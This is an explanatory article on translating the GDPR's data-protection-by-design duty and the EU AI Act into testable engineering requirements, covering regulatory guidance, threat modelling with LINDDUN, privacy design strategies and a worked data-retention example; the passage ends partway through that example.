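# Turning AI regulation into technical requirements: lessons from data protection by design

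## What data protection law and the AI Act ask of engineers

Two European Union laws require organisations to build legal safeguards into their technology. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The AI Act, in force since August 2024 and taking effect in stages, governs artificial intelligence systems and the models inside them. Both laws affect decisions that engineers make, such as what a database stores or how a team tests a model before release. But they mostly specify results rather than how to achieve them, so someone has to turn the legal requirements into technical ones. Companies and regulators have done this for eight years under Article 25 of the GDPR, "Data protection by design and by default", which requires organisations to build the law's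 principles into the way they handle data and, by default, to process only the data they need. Developers of the most capable AI models started similar work much more recently.

### Rules that state an aim

Traffic law contains both prescriptive and principle-based rules. "Do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour" is prescriptive because it specifies the conduct, and a driver and a police officer with a radar gun will agree on whether the car complied. "Drive at a speed suited to the conditions" is principle-based. It states an aim and leaves the driver to choose a speed by judging conditions such as the fog and the state of the tyres. The driver may later have to defend that judgement in court. The principle-based rule covers hazards such as black ice, which the fixed limit does not, but it leaves the driver less certain what counts as compliance.

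Legislators tend to favour principles where technology changes quickly, partly because people can get around a rule that names a technique by switching to another. Recital 15 of the GDPR, part of its non-binding preamble, gives this reason when it calls for "technologically neutral" protection to prevent circumvention (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). Speed is another reason. In 2010 Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, complained that the market was driving new technology at a pace "far beyond what legislative efforts can keep up with". Numbers written into law go out of date, so the AI Act, which contains some, needs a procedure for revising them. The European Commission (2025) says the parts of the Act that can be updated include the threshold that marks out the most powerful models and the list of high-risk uses, which the Commission must review every year.

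Article 25 states a principle, so the legislator leaves it to whoever has to comply to work out precisely what it requires. Critics think this leaves them too much to work out. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, compared the article's legal language to encryption for engineers without legal training. *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (Dewitte, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Ari Waldman as one of the article's harshest critics, who considered the wording so vague as to be meaningless. Bygrave did not go that far. He thought nobody should expect the article to guide systems development in detail, because it sets the goals and others have to develop the detail elsewhere.

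### From privacy by design to Article 25

Data protection by design began among engineers. In the early 1980s, the cryptographer David Chaum developed methods for anonymous communication and untraceable payment. Others followed with privacy-enhancing technologies, as they came to be called, which let a system do its job with less personal data or none. Ontario's privacy commissioner and the Dutch data protection authority published a joint report on these technologies in 1995. Hustinx (2009), then the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, said in his speech *Privacy by Design* that the report's case studies showed systems could offer the same functions while holding far less personal data.

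Cavoukian worked on that report. In the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy by Design* (2009), she dates her use of the phrase "privacy by design" to the 1990s and explains it as embedding privacy in the design specifications of technology. She later extended the approach to business practices and physical design. One of her early examples is Highway 407, a toll road that electronically surveilled vehicles to bill drivers automatically. After her office intervened in 1997, the road acquired what she describes as the world's first anonymous account billing system. Dewitte, however, credits the phrase to Peter Hope-Tindall in 1998, whose company later registered it as a Canadian trademark, and credits Cavoukian with making it popular in 2009 through seven "foundational principles".

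European law at that time had only a narrow version of the idea. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, required measures against the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Its recital 46 called for such measures both when an organisation designed its processing and when it carried it out, and Article 25 of the GDPR keeps that timing. Bygrave and Dewitte both stress that the directive's purpose here was security. Such measures can protect a file from unauthorised people without addressing whether the file was needed. Germany went further. A 1997 statute on online services and, from 2001, its general data protection act required systems to be designed with the aim of using as little personal data as possible.

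A woman who worked at a Finnish public hospital, which was also treating her for HIV, suspected that colleagues had read her medical record. The hospital's patient register was designed to keep only the five most recent consultations, so she could not prove it, and the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect her private life. Finnish law offered compensation for unlawful disclosure, but the judges required "practical and effective protection" that would have prevented unauthorised access in the first place. Although they never mentioned privacy by design, Bygrave argues that the judgment makes something very like it part of a state's human rights obligations, at least for health data.

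Hustinx said in 2009 that practical use of privacy-enhancing technologies had been disappointing, probably because organisations had too little incentive to adopt them. He proposed making privacy by design a basic principle of data protection and extending it to technology producers and developers. In a joint contribution to the reform of the Directive that same year, the EU's data protection authorities also asked for a principle that would bind technology designers and producers.

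The International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Resolution on Privacy by Design* (2010), adopted in Jerusalem that October, recognises privacy by design as an essential component of privacy protection. It sets out the seven principles, including "Privacy as the Default" and "Proactive not Reactive", and invites the authorities to work them into policy and legislation in their own countries. The resolution was effective as a political signal but gave engineers almost no guidance on what to build.

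The European Union's GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), introduced a general legal duty of data protection by design. Article 25 covers security and all the law's other data protection principles, including data minimisation, the rule that an organisation should process no more personal data than it needs for its purpose. The article requires "technical and organisational" measures, which include staff training and access rules as well as software.

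### Whom the GDPR binds

The duty in Article 25 falls on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller. If it pays a cloud company to store them, the cloud company is a processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf. The firm that wrote the records software may be neither. If it sells the hospital a licence and never processes patient data, Article 25 does not bind it, even though its engineers decided what the software logs and how long it keeps those logs.

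That gap was deliberate. Bygrave recounts that during the negotiations the European Parliament wanted to bind processors as well, but the Commission and the Council (the member states' governments) wanted to bind only controllers, and the narrower version was adopted. The 2009 proposals to bind designers and producers survive only in recital 78, under which producers "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account. The GDPR otherwise relies on pressure from customers, since a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees and has reason to buy products that let it comply. Bygrave doubted that controllers would have the market power to make this work. Dewitte more bluntly calls it an "inherently-flawed premise" that controllers always design the systems. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) give a partial answer in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*,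 a study of how authorities and courts have enforced the article. They write that a company that later acts as a processor may well have been a controller while it was developing the product. This helps only where the development itself involved personal data.

National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine those who breach it. Together they form the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidelines and settles disputes between them in cross-border cases.

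### The AI Act and the route to market

The AI Act is a different kind of law from data protection law. *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a comparison by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, classes it as product-safety regulation with a concern for individual rights added. Since 1985, the EU's "New Approach" to product safety has limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Ombudsman explains.

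Toy safety shows how the pattern works. EU law requires that toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. The law gives no measurement, but European standards bodies supply one in a standard that describes a small cylinder roughly the size of a toddler's throat. To test a wooden train for a one-year-old, a laboratory drops it, twists it and pulls at its wheels. The train fails if any piece that comes off fits entirely inside the cylinder. The standard is a harmonised standard because the Commission requested it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

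The manufacturer can ignore the standard and prove safety in some other way. Few do, because when a toy follows the standard, authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI describes its effect as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities.

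Before selling the train, the manufacturer must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements. A manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards covering every relevant hazard can do this itself. It tests the toy, assembles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. If the standards don't cover a hazard, or the manufacturer hasn't followed them, it must submit a sample to an independent testing body. National market surveillance authorities can later test trains already on sale and order the manufacturer to withdraw them.

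The AI Act transfers this pattern to software. Its central figure is the provider. According to the definition reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. Some of these are AI components of products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment. Once harmonised standards exist, following them will bring the same presumption that the toymaker enjoys.

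The standards are late. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2021, and its drafting has taken longer than legislators planned. In July 2026, legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to its second recital, delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment made compliance more burdensome than expected. Part of the difficulty in writing the standards is that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and nobody can measure effects on those rights the way toy experts can measure a toddler's throat to assess choking risk.

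The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained component at the core of a system, such as the language model in a chatbot. It counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and other companies can build it into many different systems. All providers of such models have some duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The European Commission explains systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day or others with equivalent impact.

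Here the Act does set a numerical threshold. It presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as one addition or multiplication). A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such machines in parallel would need about twelve days. The threshold initially determines which providers have extra duties, though the Commission can also designate models on other criteria. How much evaluation or risk reduction is enough remains unspecified by this threshold. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these providers, and no conformity assessment procedure exists for their models.

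### The one who decides and the one who supplies

The GDPR regulates an activity, the processing of personal data, and binds the controllers who decide on it, while the AI Act regulates systems and models and mainly binds whoever supplies them. According to *Regulating AI by Design*, a training text for data protection professionals, controllers have to work out for themselves what the GDPR requires in their technical setting, whereas the AI Act attaches technical requirements to the product before it goes on sale.

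Suppose the hospital buys an AI tool that reads chest scans. As controller, the hospital is responsible for why it processes the scans, who sees them and how long it keeps them. As provider, the company that sells the tool is responsible for how accurate and secure it is, whether it keeps logs and whether a doctor can effectively oversee it. If the tool contains a general-purpose model from another developer, that developer has its own duties. Regulators tried and failed to bind producers in 2009, but producers of AI now have direct obligations.

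The division is less clean in practice, because the AI Act also places some duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, and a developer that trains its tool on real patients' scans is a controller for that training. But the two positions differ in what the responsible party can know. The hospital knows its patients and its purpose, so it can judge whether a safeguard suits them. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide on safeguards before its customers know what they will use the model for.

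Under both data protection law and the AI Act, the aims in the statute still have to be turned into requirements, which are statements of what a system or organisation must do that are precise enough to check. Since 2018, controllers, standards bodies, authorities and courts have tried to do this for Article 25 of the GDPR, with mixed results. How did they do it, and how much of what they learned can the provider of a general-purpose AI model use to show that it complies with the AI Act?

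## Reading the duty with the regulators' guidance

An engineering team that wants to comply with Article 25 has to begin with the article's first paragraph, a single sentence of 114 words. The team can break this sentence down into answers to five questions.

| Question | Words of the article | What they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | "the controller" | Whoever decides why and how to process the data |
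| When? | "at the time of the determination of the means" and "at the time of the processing itself" | While choosing or designing the system, and for as long as it runs |
| What must they do? | "implement appropriate technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation" | Put safeguards in place, for example by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately |
| What must this achieve? | "implement data-protection principles, such as data minimisation, in an effective manner" | Make the GDPR's principles work in practice, meet its other requirements and protect people's rights |
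| What may they weigh? | "the state of the art", "the cost of implementation", the "nature, scope, context and purposes" of the processing, and the risks | Choose measures that suit the case |

The principles come from Article 5 of the GDPR. An organisation must handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and only for purposes it has stated. It must hold only the data it needs for those purposes, and only for as long as it needs it. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, and be able to demonstrate that it meets all of these requirements.

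In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would amend several parts of the GDPR, including the definition of personal data, but not Article 25. A narrower definition would still reduce what Article 25 covers, because the article applies only to personal data. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that added a duty to its Article 25 for online services that children are likely to use.

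### When the duty applies and what "effective" means

The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) provide the fullest official interpretation of the article. The Board published a draft in November 2019 and adopted the final text in October 2020. The guidelines do not bind controllers, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the article.

The Board reads "means" broadly, to cover everything from a system's architecture to the layout of a screen. Choosing the means includes buying software, so a hospital comes under the duty while it is still comparing records systems. In one of the Board's examples, a bank that wants a platform for loan applications writes its data protection criteria into the tender, because adding them later might be very costly or come too late. Bygrave saw a weakness in this timing, because the duty starts when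 a controller begins deciding how to process data, and a manufacturer may already have designed and built the device by then.

Once processing starts, the controller has to keep checking that its measures still work. Systems older than the GDPR are not exempt. If an organisation cannot make such a system comply, the EDPB considers that the organisation may not use it for personal data.

The Board puts effectiveness "at the heart" of data protection by design. It concludes that Article 25 prescribes no specific measure, because what works depends on the processing, and that the controller must be able to demonstrate that its measures work. The controller can do this with key performance indicators, which are measurable values that show how well it is meeting a data protection objective. The Board's examples include the percentage of false positives or false negatives, a fall in complaints,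 and faster replies to people who exercise their rights. Indicators can also be qualitative, such as an expert's assessment.

This is the closest the Board comes to asking for measurement, but the controller chooses the indicator and the Board sets no target. A hospital could truthfully report that it now answers patients' requests for their records in ten days instead of twenty-five. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't show whether the hospital holds too much data on them. The controller may also explain why it considers its measures effective instead of using indicators, so an organisation can follow the guidelines without measuring anything.

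### State of the art, cost and risk

The EDPB uses "state of the art" to mean what is on the market and most effective at achieving the objective. This is more modest than the newest and best, which is what engineers tend to mean by the term. The EDPB takes its three-level scale of technology from a 1978 decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The state of the art is the middle level, above the generally accepted rules of technology and below existing scientific knowledge and research. On this reading, a controller need not adopt a cryptographic method that exists only in research papers, but it cannot defend an outdated one by arguing that everybody still uses it.

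The standard also changes over time. A measure that was adequate when the hospital bought its system may stop being adequate, and a controller that fails to notice may be in breach without having changed anything. The Board applies the same test to organisational measures such as staff training, since poor training can undermine good technology. It published no list of technologies that currently qualify. The EDPB's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a short summary written largely for small businesses, advises that if a better, more protective technology is commercially available, "you should consider it". This is weaker than advice to adopt the technology, and the Board does not say how much better a product must be before a controller has to switch.

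The Board is stricter on cost, which includes time and staff as well as money. A controller need not spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective. In the 2026 summary, this becomes a simple rule that the controller can take the cheaper of two measures if they protect people equally well. But the measures it chooses must prevent breaches of the principles "independent of cost". This implies, though the Board does not say so, that an organisation that cannot afford any effective measure should not carry out the processing.

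The article's text does not obviously require that reading, because it lists cost alongside the other factors without ranking them. According to Bygrave's account of the negotiations, the European Parliament's draft did not let controllers consider cost, while the Commission's and the Council's drafts did. The final text included cost, but the Board's later interpretation gives Parliament much of what it had wanted.

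The remaining factors make the measures depend on the case. "Nature" means the inherent characteristics of the processing, such as whether it involves health data, and "scope" means its size and range. "Context" means the circumstances that shape what people expect, and "purpose" means the aim of the processing. A system that holds medical records needs much stronger measures than a list of public business contacts. The controller also has to estimate the risk to the people whose data it processes, meaning how likely and how severe the harm would be if it violated one of the principles. It may start from standard baselines, but it still has to assess its own case. The GDPR requires a formal impact assessment only where high risk is likely. As Bygrave points out, the duty in Article 25 has no such threshold, so it covers even a low-risk newsletter.

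### The separate duty on defaults

Under paragraph 2, default settings, which apply when nobody changes anything, may allow only what each specific purpose requires. This limit covers how much data is collected, how extensively it is processed, how long it is stored and who has access to it.

The EDPB illustrates each of these in its 2026 summary. A web form used only to send a receipt should not require a date of birth. A shop that uses a customer's location to show the nearest branch should not reuse it for personalised advertising unless the customer opts in. Systems should delete or anonymise data automatically once the retention period ends. A controller should never expose someone's data to an indefinite number of people, for instance through a search engine, unless that person has acted to allow it. The duty also covers bought software. According to the guidelines, a controller should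 switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the purpose of the processing.

Paragraph 2 does not repeat paragraph 1's list of factors that a controller may weigh. Bygrave concluded that the duty on defaults applies "apparently without qualification" and requires a result, whereas paragraph 1 mostly requires a process. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, read the duty similarly in its *Guidelines for Data Protection by Default* (2020). It concluded that protective defaults are required however low the risk, so an auditor should check them every time rather than use a risk analysis to decide whether to check them. The EDPB is less categorical, because it also applies the factors in paragraph 1 to the design of default settings. A company could rely on the EDPB's position to defend a looser default on grounds of cost, but it would still have to show that it needs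 the data.

The data a company needs depends on its purpose, which the company itself defines. A purpose such as "delivering the order" justifies collecting an address, while one as broad as "improving our service" could justify collecting almost anything. The Board tries to prevent this by requiring controllers to set specific and explicit purposes before they design the processing, but it has no measure of how specific a purpose must be.

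### Data minimisation, from principle to design

The longest part of the guidelines covers the principles one at a time. The Board lists "key design and default elements" for nearly all of them and then works through examples. The elements for transparency include clear language and information that appears when a person needs it. Those for storage limitation include automatic deletion and tests of whether anyone can recover deleted data. The Board says these lists are neither exhaustive nor binding.

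Data minimisation has ten elements, which make most sense as a series of decisions. The controller should first ask whether it can achieve its purpose without any personal data. If it can't, it should collect only what the purpose requires, and be able to show why each category is relevant and why it can't achieve the purpose by other means. Where totals or averages are enough, it should use those. If it needs individual records but no longer needs to know whose they are, it should replace the identifying details with codes and store the key separately. It should let as few people as possible see the data and make no more copies than necessary. When the purpose no longer requires the data, it should delete or anonymise them. Throughout, it should use up-to-date technology for avoiding and minimising data.

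In one of the Board's examples, a public transport company wants statistics on travellers' routes to plan timetables. Passengers pass their tickets through a reader whenever they enter or leave a vehicle or station. The company's risk assessment shows that where few people live or work, a route linked to a ticket's identifier can be enough to identify the passenger. Planning timetables does not require knowing which trips belong to the same ticket, so once a trip ends the company stores the route without the identifier. Where a route alone might still identify someone, the company takes further statistical measures, such as cutting off the beginning and end of the route.

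An engineer could turn the first decision directly into a check that the database contains no ticket identifier after a trip ends. The second is harder to check because the Board doesn't say how many passengers must share a route before it is safe to keep whole, or how much the company should cut from each end. Perhaps no single figure would suit both a city metro and a rural bus. The example also depends on a narrow purpose. If the planners wanted to know how the same people's journeys vary over a week, they would have an argument for keeping some kind of identifier, and the company would have to redo the analysis.

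The Board's other examples also describe design decisions clearly enough for a developer to act on, but without setting numbers. A bookshop that makes customers fill in their date of birth, phone number and address realises that someone who pays in advance for an e-book needs to supply none of these, so it creates separate forms for printed books and e-books. A courier company that wants to study delivery times replaces names with codes, changes the keys "frequently" and uses broad areas instead of exact addresses. A hospital opens each patient's file only to the staff treating that patient, and after discharge and billing it reduces access to a small group in each department. Such a rule would have limited which colleagues could open the Finnish patient's file in *I v. Finland*.

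In the Board's example on accuracy, an insurance company trains an AI model to help it assess risk. The company uses reliable data from a representative pool of customers, and tests the model during development and again before release to check that the results are reliable and non-discriminatory. The Board does not say what error rate would be acceptable, or how large a difference between groups would count as discrimination.

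### What the national authorities add

National authorities have written their own guides, several of them for people who build software. The AEPD's guide to defaults is the closest to one a team could work through line by line. The controller divides its processing into phases and identifies the different ways people will use the service. In the guide's example, a banking app, managing an account requires identification and finding a branch requires the customer's current location. Only a customer who wants offers from nearby shops needs continuous tracking. The app should therefore not collect by default all the data its most demanding feature uses.

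An annex lists settings that a controller could make configurable, such as using the service without an account, recording an age range instead of an age, or taking location readings less often. It also marks which settings users could control themselves. For each setting, the controller must define the possible values and choose the default. The guide ends with 19 audit checks, including whether the default is the option that minimises data most strictly and whether users who have changed a setting can return to the most restrictive one. An auditor can answer these yes or no, but the controller still decides the values, such as how often to take location readings.

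The AEPD gives one example of how a controller could derive such a value. An analyst studying a population of 40 million with 99% confidence and a 1% confidence interval might need data from fewer than 20,000 people. This limit comes from the purpose and the precision it requires, and a team could write it down and test it. The AEPD also warns against minimising too much. For example, a clinical evaluation that collects too little information to support a diagnosis defeats its purpose and treats the patient unfairly.

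The same authority's earlier *Guide to Privacy by Design* covers design in general. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it begins with six protection objectives, uses a risk assessment to derive further requirements for the system, and then explains the engineering strategies and technologies that can meet them.

Norway's authority organised its 2017 guide, *Software Development with Data Protection by Design and by Default*, around seven stages of development: training, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. This gives each member of a team a place to start, which a list of legal principles does not. At the requirements stage, the organisation sets its own tolerance levels for data protection and security. The French authority's guide for developers is a set of short practical sheets on tasks such as choosing an architecture, managing source code and testing.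 It is most specific on security, where it recommends named technologies such as TLS for encrypted connections. For data minimisation, it mostly offers questions and good practices. Security engineers had widely accepted technical standards long before the GDPR, but the amount of data needed varies from service to service.

*Data protection by design and default*, published by the law firm Taylor Wessing in 2020, compared the UK regulator's guidance with the EDPB's draft guidelines. It found the EDPB's text more detailed, "although it is not necessarily easier to digest".

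This caution about naming measures extends beyond guidance. Michelakaki and Barros Vale studied 92 cases and the guidance of 16 countries, the UK and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and found most authorities reluctant to say what an appropriate measure would be or to spell out the role of privacy-enhancing technologies. Authorities have a reason to be reluctant, since a measure they endorse today may be outdated in three years, and controllers would go on citing the endorsement. But this leaves controllers, particularly small ones, to guess which measures are appropriate.

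### Is the article too vague to build to?

*The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)* (Rubinstein and Good, 2020) is the most detailed criticism from the engineering side. It relies on privacy engineers' distinction between "hard" and "soft" privacy. Hard privacy assumes that people should not have to trust whoever runs the service, so it uses cryptography to keep personal data from reaching the company at all, in the tradition of Chaum's untraceable payments. Soft privacy assumes that the company will get the data and helps people decide well what to share, for example through cookie managers and privacy dashboards. The two approaches lead to very different systems. According to Rubinstein's abstract for an earlier draft, the difficulty comes from the GDPR itself, because data minimisation points towards hard privacy, while the rules on consent and transparency presuppose a company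 that holds the data, and Article 25 tells controllers to implement all the principles without saying which approach to prefer.

According to Rubinstein, the drafting makes this worse. The article's only example of a measure is pseudonymisation, which he considers a poor choice. The article also overlaps with other provisions that call for technical and organisational measures. *The Trouble with Article 25 (and How to Fix It)* (Calvi, 2019), which summarises a Brussels workshop on the draft, records Rubinstein's worry that this overlap may lead companies to favour organisational measures because they are cheaper and quicker than technical ones.

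At the workshop Rubinstein compared two firms in targeted advertising. One kept its business model from before the GDPR and relied on privacy policies and notices, while the other changed its system architecture to protect privacy. He argued that Article 25 does not make clear which firm complies. If he is right, the article fails to guide the choice of architecture, where it should matter most because that choice determines nearly everything that follows.

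The EDPB's final guidelines, published eight months after the article, favour the second firm without settling the matter. Under the Board's necessity element, a controller should process a category of data only if it cannot achieve its purpose by other means. The first firm would have to explain why the second firm's design would not work for it. It might reply that it has a different purpose, such as more precise targeting, and the dispute would again depend on how a company may define its purpose.

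Rubinstein and Good wanted regulators to go further and require controllers to use "mature" hard privacy technologies for data minimisation. They also proposed milder measures, such as encouraging these technologies in public sector projects and rewarding good design as well as punishing bad. They warned that without change, Article 25 would be "little more than an afterthought to ordinary GDPR compliance". The Board did not require these technologies. It accepts that controllers can use privacy-enhancing technologies once they are mature, if they suit the risk, but says they do not necessarily satisfy Article 25 on their own.

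Other lawyers think the complaint of vagueness is misplaced. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, Jasmontaite, Kamara and colleagues (2018) set out to rebut the view that Article 25 is indigestible legalese, and translated the article into high-level design requirements. Their core argument, which they had presented the year before in *Implementation of Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), is that Article 25 requires organisations to implement "already existing obligations". It doesn't need to define fairness or storage limitation because other articles of the GDPR already impose them. In their view, even the duty on defaults adds no new content and affects only the timing, by making organisations comply from the start of the processing.

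This works well where the other article is precise. The GDPR ordinarily gives a controller one month to answer a person's request for their data, and a developer can build that deadline into the system. It works less well for data minimisation. Article 5 requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary", which is no more exact than Article 25, so it gives the transport company no clearer guidance. Rubinstein and Good's criticism still holds on the question of how to build a system, because the existing obligations only set out what a controller should aim for.

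The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jasmontaite and colleagues accepted that most requirements depend on the circumstances and that many elements of the article still needed guidance. They proposed working out requirements one field at a time, and began with three cases: consumer analytics for advertising, health apps in the insurance sector, and a search engine for finding people.

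## Writing requirements that can be tested

Design requirements for a whole field, such as health apps, are still too general to build from. An engineering team needs requirements for its own system, each with an acceptance test, a check the team sets in advance to decide whether the system meets the requirement. A team can get from the law to such a test in seven steps. The table applies them, with invented numbers, to a hospital like the one in *I v. Finland*, whose register could not show which staff had opened a patient's file.

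| Step | What the team writes down | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | The rule that applies | Keep personal data confidential |
| Protected interest | What a person stands to lose | An employee who is also a patient can keep her diagnosis from colleagues |
| Threat | A specific way she could lose it | A colleague on another ward opens her file, and nobody can tell afterwards |
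| Design strategy | The general approach | Restrict access and record every use |
| Requirement | What the system must do | Only staff treating the patient can open her file, and the system logs every attempt for five years |
| Acceptance test | The check and the result that counts as a pass | Accounts from other wards try to open 200 test files; all 200 attempts fail and all 200 appear in the log |
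| Evidence kept | What would convince an outsider later | The test results, the software version and the reasons for choosing five years |

The GDPR does not prescribe this sequence, but skipping steps causes problems. A hospital that starts by buying encryption may protect its files against outsiders when the threat is an employee with a valid password. Writing the test early also exposes vague requirements, since nobody can write a test for "appropriate access" without first deciding who should have access.

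### Finding the threats

LINDDUN is a method for finding privacy threats before a system exists. Researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven maintain it. An analyst starts with a data flow diagram, a drawing that shows where personal data enter a system, where they are stored and who receives them. For each part of the diagram, the analyst asks whether any of seven types of threat could arise there. Their initials make up the method's name:

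- Linking: someone connects records about the same person, even without knowing who it is.
- Identifying: someone works out who the person is.
- Non-repudiation: a person cannot deny having done something. Security engineers usually want this, but it can endanger a whistleblower.
- Detecting: someone learns that a record exists. A file at an addiction clinic reveals a good deal even if it stays closed.
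- Data disclosure: the system collects, keeps or shares more than it should.
- Unawareness and unintervenability: people do not know what happens to their data or cannot influence it.
- Non-compliance: the processing departs from law, standards or the organisation's own policy.

The types are too broad to act on, so LINDDUN breaks each one into a "threat tree" whose lower branches describe particular causes. The result is a list of specific threats, each with a cause and a place in the diagram. According to *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), the trees also include concrete examples, and anyone may extend the collection.

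*PILLAR* (2024), which presents an AI tool for automating some of the work in LINDDUN, notes that the method requires detailed knowledge of the system, considerable manual effort to draw the diagrams, and expertise to interpret the results. A lean version called LINDDUN GO suits a discussion among colleagues from different teams, while LINDDUN PRO is systematic and exhaustive. Neither can find threats in parts of the system that the diagrams leave out. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a separate method, PRIAM, for the risk estimate that Article 25 requires.

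### Choosing a strategy

The Dutch computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman wrote that developers could choose from many privacy-enhancing technologies once they were writing code, but were "basically empty handed" at the start of a project, when the most consequential decisions are made. In *Privacy Design Strategies* (2012), he therefore derived eight general strategies from data protection law.

Hoepman pictured a system as a database table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. Four of his strategies change the table. Minimising means having fewer rows and columns. Separating means splitting the table so that data collected for different purposes are hard to combine. Abstracting, which he originally called "aggregate", means storing less detail, such as an age group instead of a date of birth. Hiding means making the entries unreadable or impossible to connect to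 a person, for example by encrypting them. The other four strategies apply to the organisation, which should inform people, give them control over their data, enforce a privacy policy internally, and be able to demonstrate all this to an authority.

Designers use the strategies to turn a rough idea of a system into goals for its design. A later booklet with the same title, Hoepman (2022), *Privacy Design Strategies*, breaks the strategies down into tactics and shows how much an early decision can change. A toll road could identify every car at each entrance and exit, which would give the operator a record of everyone's driving habits. Or each car could carry a small box that deducts the toll from an account. The operator could not turn the first design into the second by adding encryption later.

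Regulators have taken up the strategies. The AEPD devotes a chapter of its design guide to them, and *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, also sets them out. Hoepman describes them as translating vague legal norms into "concrete design requirements", though this overstates how concrete they are. For example, his tactic of removing data as soon as they are no longer necessary is clearer than Article 25 but still doesn't specify when a developer should delete anything. He does acknowledge that good design can't make processing lawful if an organisation has no lawful reason to process the data.

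### Where privacy-enhancing technologies fit

There are two more layers between a strategy and a working product. A design pattern is a reusable solution to a common problem, and a privacy-enhancing technology puts the pattern into practice. Suppose a shop lets customers post photos with their reviews. Phones often store the location in the photo file, so a customer who photographs a lamp at home may publish their address. The strategy is to minimise, and the tactic is to strip out data the shop does not need. Bellemans and colleagues list a pattern for this, "Strip Invisible Metadata", and the technology is software that removes the metadata from the file.

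The EDPB's view is that such technologies do not necessarily satisfy Article 25 on their own. Most of them only keep data confidential or reduce the amount of data, which leaves the GDPR's other principles unaddressed. Software that removes a location from a photo, for example, does nothing to make the shop's use of its sales records transparent. The technologies also depend on the people who use them, since encryption protects little if every employee has the key. *Regulating AI by Design* recommends combining these technologies with staff training, access limits and records of who used the data. It adds that some are not ready for general use, such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that remain encrypted but needs a great deal of computing power.

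Choosing a technology is also the weakest step in getting from a threat to a requirement. Bellemans and colleagues review studies in which Ala'a Al-Momani and co-authors tried to protect passengers' privacy in a robotaxi service. Al-Momani's team identified threats with LINDDUN and looked for solutions in a public catalogue of privacy patterns. A single threat often needed several patterns, with no guidance on combining them. The catalogue had 59 patterns for organisational processes and only 19 for the data themselves, and the team had to propose new ones for deleting data and for replacing sensitive data. They then tried three published methods for selecting technologies and a simpler approach based on Hoepman's strategies. None was adequate. The methods listed candidates but gave little help in choosing between them, and they treated each threat separately, although a technology that removes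 one threat can create another.

This is only one system, and a demanding one. An online shop would be easier. Still, the studies suggest that a team should expect these methods to supply options, but will have to choose among them and set the numbers itself.

### A worked example: deleting old orders

An invented online shop that sells sports equipment may keep personal data only as long as its purposes require, a legal duty called storage limitation. In this example, buyers in the shop's country can claim for defects for two years after delivery, and tax law requires sellers to keep invoices for seven years.

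The interest at stake is that customers should not have to worry about old orders, which can reveal an injury, a pregnancy or a former address. The main threat is that a thief copies the database and finds ten years of orders, many from people who have forgotten the shop. The data flow diagram shows that each order goes to the order database, a search tool for customer service, an email service, an invoice archive and the nightly backups. The shop chooses to minimise the data by deleting it on time, and to separate it by letting only the shop's accountants open the invoice archive.

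To set the periods, the shop asks what each kind of data is for and when that purpose ends.

| Data | Purpose | When the period ends |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number and delivery instructions | Delivering the parcel | 30 days after delivery |
| Order record, including email address | Handling claims for defects | 25 months after delivery |
| Invoice | Complying with tax law | Seven years after the end of the year of sale |

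Thirty days leaves time to report a missing parcel. The 25th month covers claims that customers send on the last day of the two years.

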